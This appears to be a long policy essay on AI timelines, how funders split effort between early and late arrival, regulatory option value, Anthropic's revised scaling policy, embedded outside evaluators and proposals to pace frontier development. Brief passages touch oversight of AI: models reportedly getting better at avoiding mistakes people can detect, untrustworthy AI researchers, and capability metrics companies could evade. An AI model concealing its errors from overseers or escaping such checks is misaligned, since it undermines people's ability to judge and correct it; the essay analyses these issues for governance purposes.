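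The AI Futures Project's early milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gives a simple way to estimate the date. Kokotajlo guessed that AI already made coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that the automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of around May 2028.

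This estimate depends heavily on the starting speed-up. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. An experiment by METR found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 would delay the date to spring 2030. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, lowered his model's probabilities because they seemed overconfident, leaving a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

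The forecasts shortened again after November 5, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the company and concluded that AI development there was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI itself. They would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They mean an AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human research team working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

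Others read the same evidence differently. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, which it called proprietary, so outsiders can't check METR's conclusion. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasters rely too much on tests with clear right answers. Naam cites internal figures from OpenAI and Google that show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario had implied. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called METR's result unsurprising in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), but his later post *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

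Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that informed people disagree so widely that everyone should spread their probability over many years instead of choosing between short and long timelines. His median for AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong, and that doubles the pace of science, is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. In July 2026 he told Robert Wiblin that transformative AI was likely a decade away (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, 2026). Both statements came before METR's report, which might have changed his view.

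Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different events. A company could replace its researchers with AI well before the pace of science everywhere doubles. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are also conditional on development going as fast as possible, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work. Allowing for further pauses would make the forecast dates later. The remaining gap is large enough to affect which projects a funder should choose.

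### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Suppose a funder at the end of 2026 gives equal weight to two views. In one, powerful AI has a constant chance of arriving each year, with a median arrival one year away, and in the other the median is twelve years away, as in Ord's forecast. The table shows the chance that projects of different lengths finish in time.

| Length of project | Median one year away | Median twelve years away | Even mixture |
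|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 71% | 97% | 84% |
| 1 year | 50% | 94% | 72% |
| 3 years | 13% | 84% | 48% |
| 5 years | 3% | 75% | 39% |
| 10 years | 0.1% | 56% | 28% |

A three-year project has about the same chance of success under the mixture as under a constant hazard of 25%, but starting it two years late lowers that chance much less under the mixture. The chance falls from 48% to 39%, compared with 47% to 29% under the constant hazard, because the project would probably have failed anyway if AI arrived early. Almost all of a long project's chance of success therefore comes from the case where AI arrives late. The funder should judge long projects by how useful they would be in that case, and choose short projects to cover the early one.

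A simple calculation shows how to split a budget. Let a be the share that goes to work for early arrival and q the probability of early arrival. Let k be how much more a given amount of progress counts in the early case, and assume that progress grows with the 0.3 power of spending, as Cook guessed. The best split is

a / (1 − a) = (qk / (1 − q))^(1/0.7)

If early arrival has a 20% chance and k = 1, the funder should put 12% of the budget into it. If k = 3, the share rises to 40%. Two good reasons for k to be above 1 are that the world would be less prepared for early arrival and that people who start work in the 2030s can help only with late arrival. Because returns diminish, the funder should never put the whole budget into either case.

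Ord recommends this kind of hedging to governments and academics, who mostly behave as if AI will come late. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone too far the other way. For example, he thinks there is about a 20% chance that transformative AI will come within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. If someone's best option before allowing for timelines takes five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses that it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for them.

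Plans for advanced AI arriving late also have to allow for changes in the world. By 2035, different companies could be leading, export controls could have helped create a Chinese chip industry, and the public could feel much more strongly about AI. Researchers who have spent years predicting imminent disaster may have lost their credibility. So Ord favours general skills and institutions over projects that depend on who is in charge now.

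He also warns against waiting for the experts to agree, because he thinks the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is almost here. A minister who waits until then will have only crude options left. Mowshowitz similarly argues that plans should not assume more time than 2027 allows, but should still work if the crucial events come later.

### Leaving the research to later AI

Short timelines are also the strongest argument for holding back. If AI will soon do research much faster and better than people, human work done now may be almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, someone searching for new drugs by hand today will only make a difference until that happens.

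In its strongest form, the argument for leaving problems to later AI covers almost every problem that powerful AI could cause. On this view, superintelligence will either be misaligned and take over, in which case no other preparation will have mattered, or be aligned and able to solve the remaining problems for us. Aligning AI with its makers' aims is then the only thing worth working on now. Even this version of the argument does not justify putting off alignment research, unless AI that is not yet superintelligent can safely do it.

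MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the argument works only if AI that can help arrives before the problem and before every good chance to deal with it. A problem may arrive before such AI does. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then control superintelligence when it was developed. Sometimes people can postpone the problem. An international agreement not to send settlers or probes beyond the Solar System, for example, would leave time to consult better AI about how to govern space.

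In other cases, the chance to prevent a problem comes well before the problem itself. Countries are now forming rules on autonomous weapons that may last for decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on the use of space by about 2027, and the last important one has stood for nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate and officials need time to learn a subject, and AI may not shorten either process much. Most people in office when superintelligence arrives will have won their positions beforehand.

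The chance to share power may also be temporary. Before anyone knows who will win the race, the United States and China could each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the benefits to a 20% chance of everything. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to agree to share. Such a deal would be similar to the Baruch Plan, except that the two sides would bargain as rough equals.

| Problem | Can it wait for better AI? | Why |
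|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Mostly | AI will soon do far more of it |
| Controlling nanotechnology | Mostly, though a few experts would help | It will probably come late |
| Preventing an AI-assisted coup | No | It could happen first, and the plotters would control later AI |
| Agreeing to share the benefits of superintelligence | No | The winner would have no reason to agree afterwards |
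| Preparing officials to use AI advice | No | People and institutions change slowly |

Work done today can also make AI useful sooner, for instance by collecting data, writing precise research questions and changing rules that stop civil servants from using the best models. This preparation for automated research has its own deadline. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that gaining even a few months could matter, because AI that can solve a problem might then arrive before the problem does.

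The argument also shows how to divide a single project. Suppose one year of the three-year project is spent on experiments and reaching agreement among people, which AI can't speed up, and AI will eventually do the other two years' work ten times as fast. If humans leave everything until that AI appears, the project will take 1.2 years from then, which is too late if the results are due within six months. If humans finish the slow year's work now, AI can do the rest in about ten weeks. So when the parts can be separated, people should do the slow ones first and leave the ones that AI can speed up.

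It is hard to predict how long that final period will last. The AI Futures Project models the time between an automated coder and AI that matches the best human experts at almost every mental task. Halstead thought the model might overlook steps that have to happen in sequence, so he gave a 25% chance that an unknown obstacle of this kind would make the period last at least six months. Leaving research until then also assumes that the AI, and whoever directs it, will be trustworthy.

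### What AI can do for safety research so far

By late 2026 AI was speeding up some research, but estimates of how much vary widely. Anthropic's staff reported a 1.25-fold speed-up in coding in September 2025 and a fourfold speed-up in April 2026, but the earlier figure came from heavy users of its coding tool, and the AI Futures Project thinks staff probably overestimate. The AI Futures Project also cites a private estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up for AI research work as a whole. METR estimates a speed-up of about twofold in Anthropic's progress, rather than in its staff's work, and this figure mostly measures scores on well-specified tests. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

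Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, suggest that Claude Opus 5 is as good as human experts at choosing promising research directions on tasks with checkable answers. Ord thinks the prospects for AI improving itself depend largely on whether progress comes from many small improvements, which current models may be able to make, or from rare original ideas, which they have not yet shown they can produce. He also worries that models have become better at avoiding mistakes that people can detect, which could make them look more capable than they are.

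This evidence is stronger for ordinary AI development than for safety research. A developer can measure whether a new training method raises a test score, but can't directly measure whether a system will behave well in a situation nobody has tried. That makes it harder to tell whether an AI researcher has solved a safety problem or only produced something that looks like a solution. Naam's comparison also suggests AI does worse at messy real tasks than at tidy ones, and a lot of safety research is messy.

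If AI speeds up development more than safety, leaving research for later becomes riskier. Suppose AI doubles the pace of development, and with it the yearly hazard of arrival, from 25% to 50%. Suppose it makes half of the three-year safety project four times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest. The project then takes less than two years, but its chance of finishing in time still falls from 47% to 39%. AI would have to make the whole project twice as fast to keep the original chance.

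A funder deciding whether to wait for automated researchers needs to know how quickly AI is improving at safety research compared with the rest of AI development. Halstead thinks it plausible that AI's unreliable reasoning and aims will slow automation. That would leave more time to solve the safety problem, but a company could also find a way to make AI researchers productive without making them trustworthy.

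## Policies that keep later choices open

Safety researchers who expect to run out of time can start sooner or choose shorter projects. Governments and developers can also try to gain time by slowing development, or prepare to act faster once a danger becomes clear. Building up a regulator is like buying a financial option, because the government pays now so that it can act later. The table compares three such policies that governments and companies tried or debated in 2026.

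| Policy | What it costs | What it guards against | Who holds the choice | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a government's capacity to regulate | Public money and some risk of misuse | The chance to make good rules passes | Whoever governs when the time comes | Officials never use it, or misuse it |
| A developer's promise to stop at a threshold | Possibly its lead | Dangerous systems arrive before safeguards | The developer, who can rewrite the promise | Rivals carry on and the developer drops it |
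| A joint slowdown | Delayed benefits and the work of checking | A rival moves first, or time runs out for research | Every party, since each can leave | A party cheats or refuses to join |

### Paying now for the ability to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should prepare to regulate advanced AI without yet regulating it heavily. They assume there is a real possibility that transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that a technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that the institutions to provide that oversight take years to build.

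The fourth assumption, that a competent regulator takes a long time to set up, is the reason to act now. A government that could set one up in a month could wait. Winter and Bullock point out that officials have to recruit scarce experts, arrange secure testing and draft lawful powers, and they expect that a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will be too late. They don't estimate how many years these preparations take. Their best evidence is that American and European agencies are already struggling to hire AI specialists, whom companies can pay many times more.

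Suppose that once a danger becomes clear, the opportunity to deal with it disappears at a hazard rate of 25% a year. A government that needs three years to set up a regulator has a 47% chance of acting in time, while one that has prepared and needs only six months has an 88% chance. If acting in time is worth 100, and there is a 20% chance that the government will ever need to act, preparing is worth about 8.

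Winter and Bullock also want governments to hold back detailed rules, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to deal with home taping just before personal computers made it mostly obsolete. They think the hands-off treatment of the early Internet has held up better. Two cases can't prove a general rule, but California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar weakness. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, since an agency can change a definition faster than a legislature can. They admit that legislators probably added the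 $100 million threshold to reassure small firms, which have less protection if officials can change it.

Many of the steps they would take now overlap with the process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend, such as incident reporting, audits and whistleblower protection. They also call for better pay and faster hiring for government experts and for security standards to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights, and they warn Congress not to override state AI laws before it settles on a federal rule. They consider the burden on companies negligible. By their account, a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email the government every few months.

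Since companies would lose so little, Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit. In their view, a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would still be worth its price, because in the other 5% of cases it could affect the most important invention in history. This assumes that a useless measure only wastes money, which their critics dispute.

### Who uses the capacity, and for what

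Preparing to regulate protects people only if officials later act. If they would act only half of the time, the value of preparing in the example falls from 8 to 4. A reader of Bullock's (2026) shorter version of the argument, in the newsletter AI Frontiers, commented that the harder problem is deciding when to exercise the option. Winter and Bullock mention "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated event occurs, but don't propose any particular event. They also argue against overriding state laws by pointing out that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, but that slow pace is a problem for their own plan too. If a well-informed agency discovered a danger and needed a new statute to respond, it would still have to wait for Congress, the slowest part of the process.

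Even after a company has built a system, tests can find a dangerous ability before release, and better security can prevent a theft altogether. Another reader of AI Frontiers was therefore too sweeping in complaining that reports, audits and whistleblowing can only limit the damage because they all happen after the system is built.

The plan is also convenient for the industry. Winter and Bullock select policies partly because they cost companies almost nothing, which rules out most of what companies would resist. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the Biden reporting rule but did not object to its basic idea, and both have asked for more government testing of models. Bullock replies that companies benefit from competent regulators because a well-informed government can respond with narrower rules if the public suddenly demands action.

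Light rules that companies approve of can still be good policy, depending on whether they make stricter rules more or less likely. Winter and Bullock advise supporters of strict regulation to back light rules now and keep campaigning for more. This is good advice if early laws train officials and produce evidence, but not if legislators pass a reporting law and decide that it is enough. California has not so far returned to the shutdown requirement it dropped.

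The most serious objection is that governments may misuse what they build. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, supports every recommendation in the essay but warns in *Import AI 456* that a motivated government can make a power far more forceful than its drafters intended. Winter and Bullock leave emergency powers off their list because of this danger. They think the American government was already abusing such powers in its dispute with Anthropic over a defence contract, when it took or threatened steps to shut the company out of military supply chains and force it to modify a model. They add that in a real emergency, people might want the government to be able to do those things.

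They rely on elected officials to oversee the regulators, which is less reassuring if the president is the one misusing them. One of Bullock's readers pointed out that the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The commission has done much of the regulating of technology companies.

Misuse affects the calculation more than money does. Suppose that in the 80% of cases where the government turns out not to need the regulator, there is a 10% chance that it misuses the regulator and does harm worth 50. The expected harm is 4, which cancels the value of preparing if officials would act only half the time. So it makes sense to begin with measures that give the government information and expertise, and to be much more careful with powers to compel.

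### A promise to stop

A developer can also make a conditional commitment, promising to go no further once its models reach a stated level of capability unless it has put stated safeguards in place. Until then, it can keep working, and it doesn't have to decide in advance whether its models will become dangerous. The developer gives up almost nothing by making this promise while its models are far below that level.

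The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter ones for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It defined the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and above largely blank, expecting to fill them in later.

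Over the next two years Anthropic kept the pledge and adjusted the details. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because teams had been rushing their tests under the shorter one. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which mainly protect against the use of its models to make chemical or biological weapons. That month it also dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop theft by sophisticated insiders.

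In version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed for the higher levels alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition".

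Anthropic now publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It still promises to delay development in two situations, described in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. In April it added that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances it thinks appropriate.

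Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one rival's safety is in doubt. This fairly describes late 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were a few weeks apart. A promise to stop would also be most valuable to everyone else in such a race. The condition about safe competitors becomes harder to meet as the number of competitors grows. If each has an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence of safety, the chance that all of them do is 51% with three competitors and 33% with five.

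Anthropic's defence is that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. This is the familiar argument that losing the option would leave the world worse than it was before. It could be correct, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023 too. Back then, Anthropic hoped that governments and other companies would join in by the time it reached the difficult thresholds. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt similar frameworks within months, but copying a framework is much easier than agreeing to stop.

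Critics have been harsher. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders regard the change as a broken commitment, and that some now consider safety promises by AI companies worthless. The latter view goes too far, because Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards against weapons, and those still exist. But rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that becomes hard to keep if the company that made it can amend it. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting a trust that the company set up, and the original pledge was becoming harder to keep as competition increased.

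A promise that depends on rivals can sustain restraint but not start it. If every developer adopted Anthropic's conditions, all of them could hold back once each had good evidence about the others, but until then none would have to hold back first. Better evidence about competitors would therefore make such promises more useful, though it would not remove the ambiguity in the thresholds. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could double the pace of AI progress. The range in METR's November estimate extended well above and below a doubling, so even a careful outside study could not determine for certain whether Anthropic had reached the threshold.

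### Slowing down together

Rivals could try to solve this problem by slowing down together. Suppose the 25% yearly hazard comes from five developers who each have a 5% chance per year of producing powerful AI. A three-year safety project then has a 47% chance of finishing in time. That chance rises to only 51% if one developer works at half speed, but to 69% if all five do. A single six-week pause by all five would raise it from 47% to about 49%.

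The *Pacing the Frontier* letter asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This would prepare for a slowdown without beginning one. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. The group had earlier published a plan in which an international agreement came first, but now thinks it may be better to start with American regulation.

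The AI Futures Project also claims that the United States could require its companies to pace development today with little setup, although preparation would make this cheaper and more effective. One reader replied that no law allows the government to do this. Even the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act covers only individual models and would not let anyone set the industry's pace.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known proposal from inside the industry in September 2026. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, for democratic governments and companies to govern the pace of AI together, and for the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export restrictions. By December, companies had made the most progress on bringing in outside evaluators.

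### Evaluators inside the companies

On October 15, Anthropic started to give a team from METR access similar to that of its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one part of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

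The terms were hard to agree on. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open later in the talks. The companies still choose their own evaluators, so a strict evaluator risks not being invited back.

Six people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that the comparison is unfavorable to the company, because big banks get whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He called the arrangement a pilot and said its findings should be treated as pilot results.

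OpenAI promised in September to match Anthropic, and by early December it had announced that it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluator (Mowshowitz, *AI #197*). Mowshowitz praises both commitments in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but says the companies have not delivered the full access they promised, since even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

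Evaluators could help a joint slowdown by supplying the evidence that Anthropic's two remaining promises depend on. If each developer hosted a team that could confirm its safeguards, the others could respond to facts instead of guesses. A team that reported only whether a company was keeping to a limit would also avoid revealing to close rivals how small the gap between them was. Every leading developer would need evaluators with similar powers for this to work. Six companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, signed a White House accord in September pledging to use independent evaluators or auditors, but the accord is voluntary.

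### From voluntary steps to law

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law with five parts, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier itself. This is much more than he asked for in June, when Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his call for mandatory testing and his complaint that legislation moves very slowly. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before releasing it, and that a regulator could ban a release.

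He also announced steps that Anthropic was taking alone. It delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next flagship model from November to January. It paused the general release of new advanced models, and it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. Smaller experiments are continuing, so the delay will set the company back by less than the full six weeks.

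The 14-day wait delays a company's research only slightly today, but the delay would grow as models improved. If a new model makes research 20% faster, two weeks without it sets the company back a little over two days of work. If it makes research twice as fast, the setback is a week, and a company that trained such models every month would lose nearly a quarter of its time. The wait is therefore a sensible speed limit, since it has little effect unless AI is speeding up its own development.

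Anthropic had gone public on November 19, and its shares jumped on the news that it was delaying the release of its next model, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's trading shows very little about the long-run cost of a delay, but it weakens the claim that shareholders will never tolerate a pause.

Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. OpenAI also suggested tracking progress by the perplexity of its base models, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Perplexity would be easy to calculate but also easy to evade, because companies can later use reinforcement learning to make a model much more capable without changing its base model's perplexity. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing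 2.0' Problem* had already predicted in October that the company would struggle to get all the leading developers to agree on a method. Anthropic does not have a full method ready either, and plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026)).

Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's five principles but doubts that they would have much effect. Companies already test their models before release, and a reluctant company could technically comply with a rule about risk reports without revealing much. He notes that Anthropic itself keeps one safety framework to comply with California's law and a separate one that it works from. A regulator with the power to block a release would have more effect if it had the expertise to use that power. Amodei's plan therefore depends on governments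 building that expertise, which is slow work that Winter and Bullock want them to start now.

### The president and China

A US pacing law would need either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, which the new Democratic majorities do not have. Trump has ruled out slowing down. In late September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day he signed the accord with the six companies he vowed never to "stifle" AI, as CBS News and the Associated Press reported. Unless he changes his mind, which another serious incident might cause, a joint slowdown before 2029 would have to be voluntary.

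Amodei opposes a complete stop, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because its benefits are great. He also believes that developers can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that the worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause by America alone. He asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, and why he is confident that Anthropic would notice if its models could no longer be made safe. Both questions are fair, and the second is especially pressing because Anthropic has found its own thresholds too ambiguous to apply.

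An agreement with China is the least advanced part of the plan. In September the two governments agreed to set up a line for reporting AI incidents and hold further talks. The line could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and it gives officials practice in sharing information. The September agreement doesn't limit what either country builds or provide for inspections.

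Keeping the export restrictions, as Amodei wants, would make a larger deal both easier and harder to reach. The restrictions limit China's supply of advanced chips, which helps preserve an American lead and makes it safer for American companies to slow down. But under a deal that left them in place, China would have to accept limits on its AI while the United States kept its advantage, a position much like the Soviet Union's under the Baruch Plan. A Chinese government that expected to catch up would have little reason to agree unless the United States offered something in return, such as gradually easing the restrictions as inspectors confirmed that both sides were keeping to the limits.

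## Whether urgency justifies acting when the effects are unclear

Building a regulator or negotiating a joint slowdown takes years, and people who have to decide sooner often hear that they must not wait, usually because a worse actor will go ahead or the chance won't come again. These warnings often concern acts whose long-run effects nobody can judge, and a deadline does not make those effects any clearer.

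### The publishing decision with a range of probabilities

The developer deciding whether to publish a powerful AI system initially estimated a 60% chance that publication would do good worth 100 and a 40% chance that it would do harm worth 80. Suppose the developer can now say only that the chance of good is between 40% and 60%. The expected value of publishing today is then between −8 and 28. The developer can still wait for a study that will reveal whether publication would do good or harm. The developer follows the maximality rule, so it prefers one option to another only if that option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range.

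If losing the option would leave the world as it was (R = 0), waiting is worth 40s at the bottom of the range and 60s at the top, where s is the probability that the option survives. At the bottom, waiting is always better, because publishing loses 8 on average. At the top, waiting is better only if s is above 0.47, the break-even found earlier. The developer should therefore wait if s is above 0.47. If s is lower, waiting is better at the bottom of the range and publishing is better at the top, so the rule permits either choice. A deadline short enough to push s below 0.47 therefore makes publishing permissible but not required.

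The result changes if losing the option means that a careless rival does harm worth 40. Publishing now is then better on every probability if s is below 0.40, and waiting is better on every probability if s is above 0.68. Between those values, neither choice is better on every probability. At a hazard rate of 25% a year, the developer should wait for a study that takes less than about a year and a half, and publish at once if the study would take more than about three years and eight months.

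The table shows how bad or good the alternative has to be before the rule gives a verdict.

| Chance that the option survives | Publish now if R is below | Wait if R is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −13 | 24 |
| 30% | −29 | 14 |
| 50% | −56 | −4 |
| 70% | −120 | −47 |

If a developer has a 30% chance of keeping its option, urgency justifies publishing only if the developer firmly believes that the alternative is worse than −29. If it thinks the rival might do harm worth 40 or good worth 20, then R could be anywhere from −40 to 20, and the rule doesn't settle whether to publish.

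The range causes no trouble in one common case, when the rival would publish much the same system, because R then rises and falls with the chance that the system is good. With s at 0.5, publishing is worth between −8 and 28, and waiting between 16 and 44. A participant in *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, a 2026 discussion on the EA Forum, a website about effective philanthropy, explained that such overlapping ranges don't make a tie, because the maximality rule compares the options at each probability in turn. At 40%, waiting is worth 16 and publishing −8, and at 60%, waiting is worth 44 and publishing 28, so waiting is better throughout the range. A developer unsure whether a technology is good therefore has no reason to hurry just because someone else is about to release the same thing.

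### What the two warnings have to prove

"This is the last chance" is a claim about s. Even if s is zero, publishing is better at every probability only if R is below −8, so the warning can be true without giving a reason to act. Similarly, a minister who learns that the licensing bill will never come back loses the option of waiting and must either pass the law or reject it for good. She was clueless about which of those was better before she learned of the deadline, and the deadline doesn't change that.

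Someone who is clueless about the long-run effects can judge some parts of the claim that "a worse actor will do it" better than others. Outsiders can check whether a rival tests its models for dangerous abilities and how often its systems have escaped, but not whether one country's dominance would lead to a better world in two centuries than another's. A victory for the more democratic side might spread better values, but rushing to win might also make it more likely that nobody controls the result.

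Experts disagree about whether delay or haste is more dangerous. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania, examines whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the competitive race itself. If the ambiguous period is the greater danger, a slower pace prolongs it. If the race is the greater danger, trying to get through that period quickly makes matters worse. Someone who finds both views credible doesn't know whether waiting would turn out better or worse than hurrying.

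The warning against waiting is strongest when it predicts a specific, early harm that acting would prevent. For example, a hospital might know that a supplier is about to install an untested diagnostic system, and that buying a tested one this week would prevent the installation. Few claims about the AI race are this specific.

If the developer has no firm belief about R, the rule permits it either to publish or to wait, so it can't truthfully say that it had no choice.

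### Acting alone on one's own estimate

Permission to act becomes more dangerous when many people have it, because the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study people who each have the power to do something that affects everyone. All of them want the common good, and each estimates the value of the act with some random error. If the act has a true value V below zero, the chance that at least one of N people wrongly judges it to be good is

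1 − F(−V)^N

where F(x) is the chance that one person's error is below x. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the act has a true value of −1. A single person goes ahead by mistake 16% of the time. With two people the chance is 29%, with four it is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. Nobody in the model is selfish, and nobody's estimates lean towards optimism on average.

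Bostrom and colleagues give a historical example that closely resembles the AI race. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He assumed that others had noticed too, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge his decision, but he had acted because he expected a worse actor to build the bomb, and he came to think he had misjudged how likely that was.

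When several people could each take an action on their own, they can start by sharing their evidence. If they can't, each can ask what the act would be worth if she were the most optimistic person in the group, since her decision changes the outcome only in that case. In one version of their model, where true values vary as much as the errors in people's estimates, Bostrom and colleagues find that the only person able to act should go ahead if her estimate is above zero. With two people able to act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1.

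The same reasoning applies to the publishing example. Suppose the developer starts with a 60% chance that publishing would do good, then learns that another developer studied the same question about a similar system and held back. If such judgements are right 70% of the time, the chance falls to 39%, and publishing loses nearly 10 on average. A second refusal lowers the chance to 22%. These refusals count as evidence only if the other developers were judging the common good. If one held back for lack of money or fear of a lawsuit, its refusal is little evidence that publishing would do harm. A developer who expects to be beaten may instead see the others' restraint as a chance to go first, and hurry.

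An early mover also removes other people's options. Suppose the developer has a favourable result from the study that is right 80% of the time, which raises the chance of good to 86% and makes publishing worth about 74. A regulator is running a perfect study of the same system. If R = 0, waiting for that study is worth about 86s, so the developer should wait if s, the option's chance of surviving, is more than 87%. A developer that counts only its own research would publish at once, too early for the regulator's study to prevent any harm.

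*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle of conformity, which holds that people should be slower to act alone. The concession weakens the principle as a general rule, since others can often answer or undo a mistake. It matters less for an act that is hard to undo, such as publishing a model's weights. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, thinking that a few could do little harm, and no one has managed to get rid of them since.

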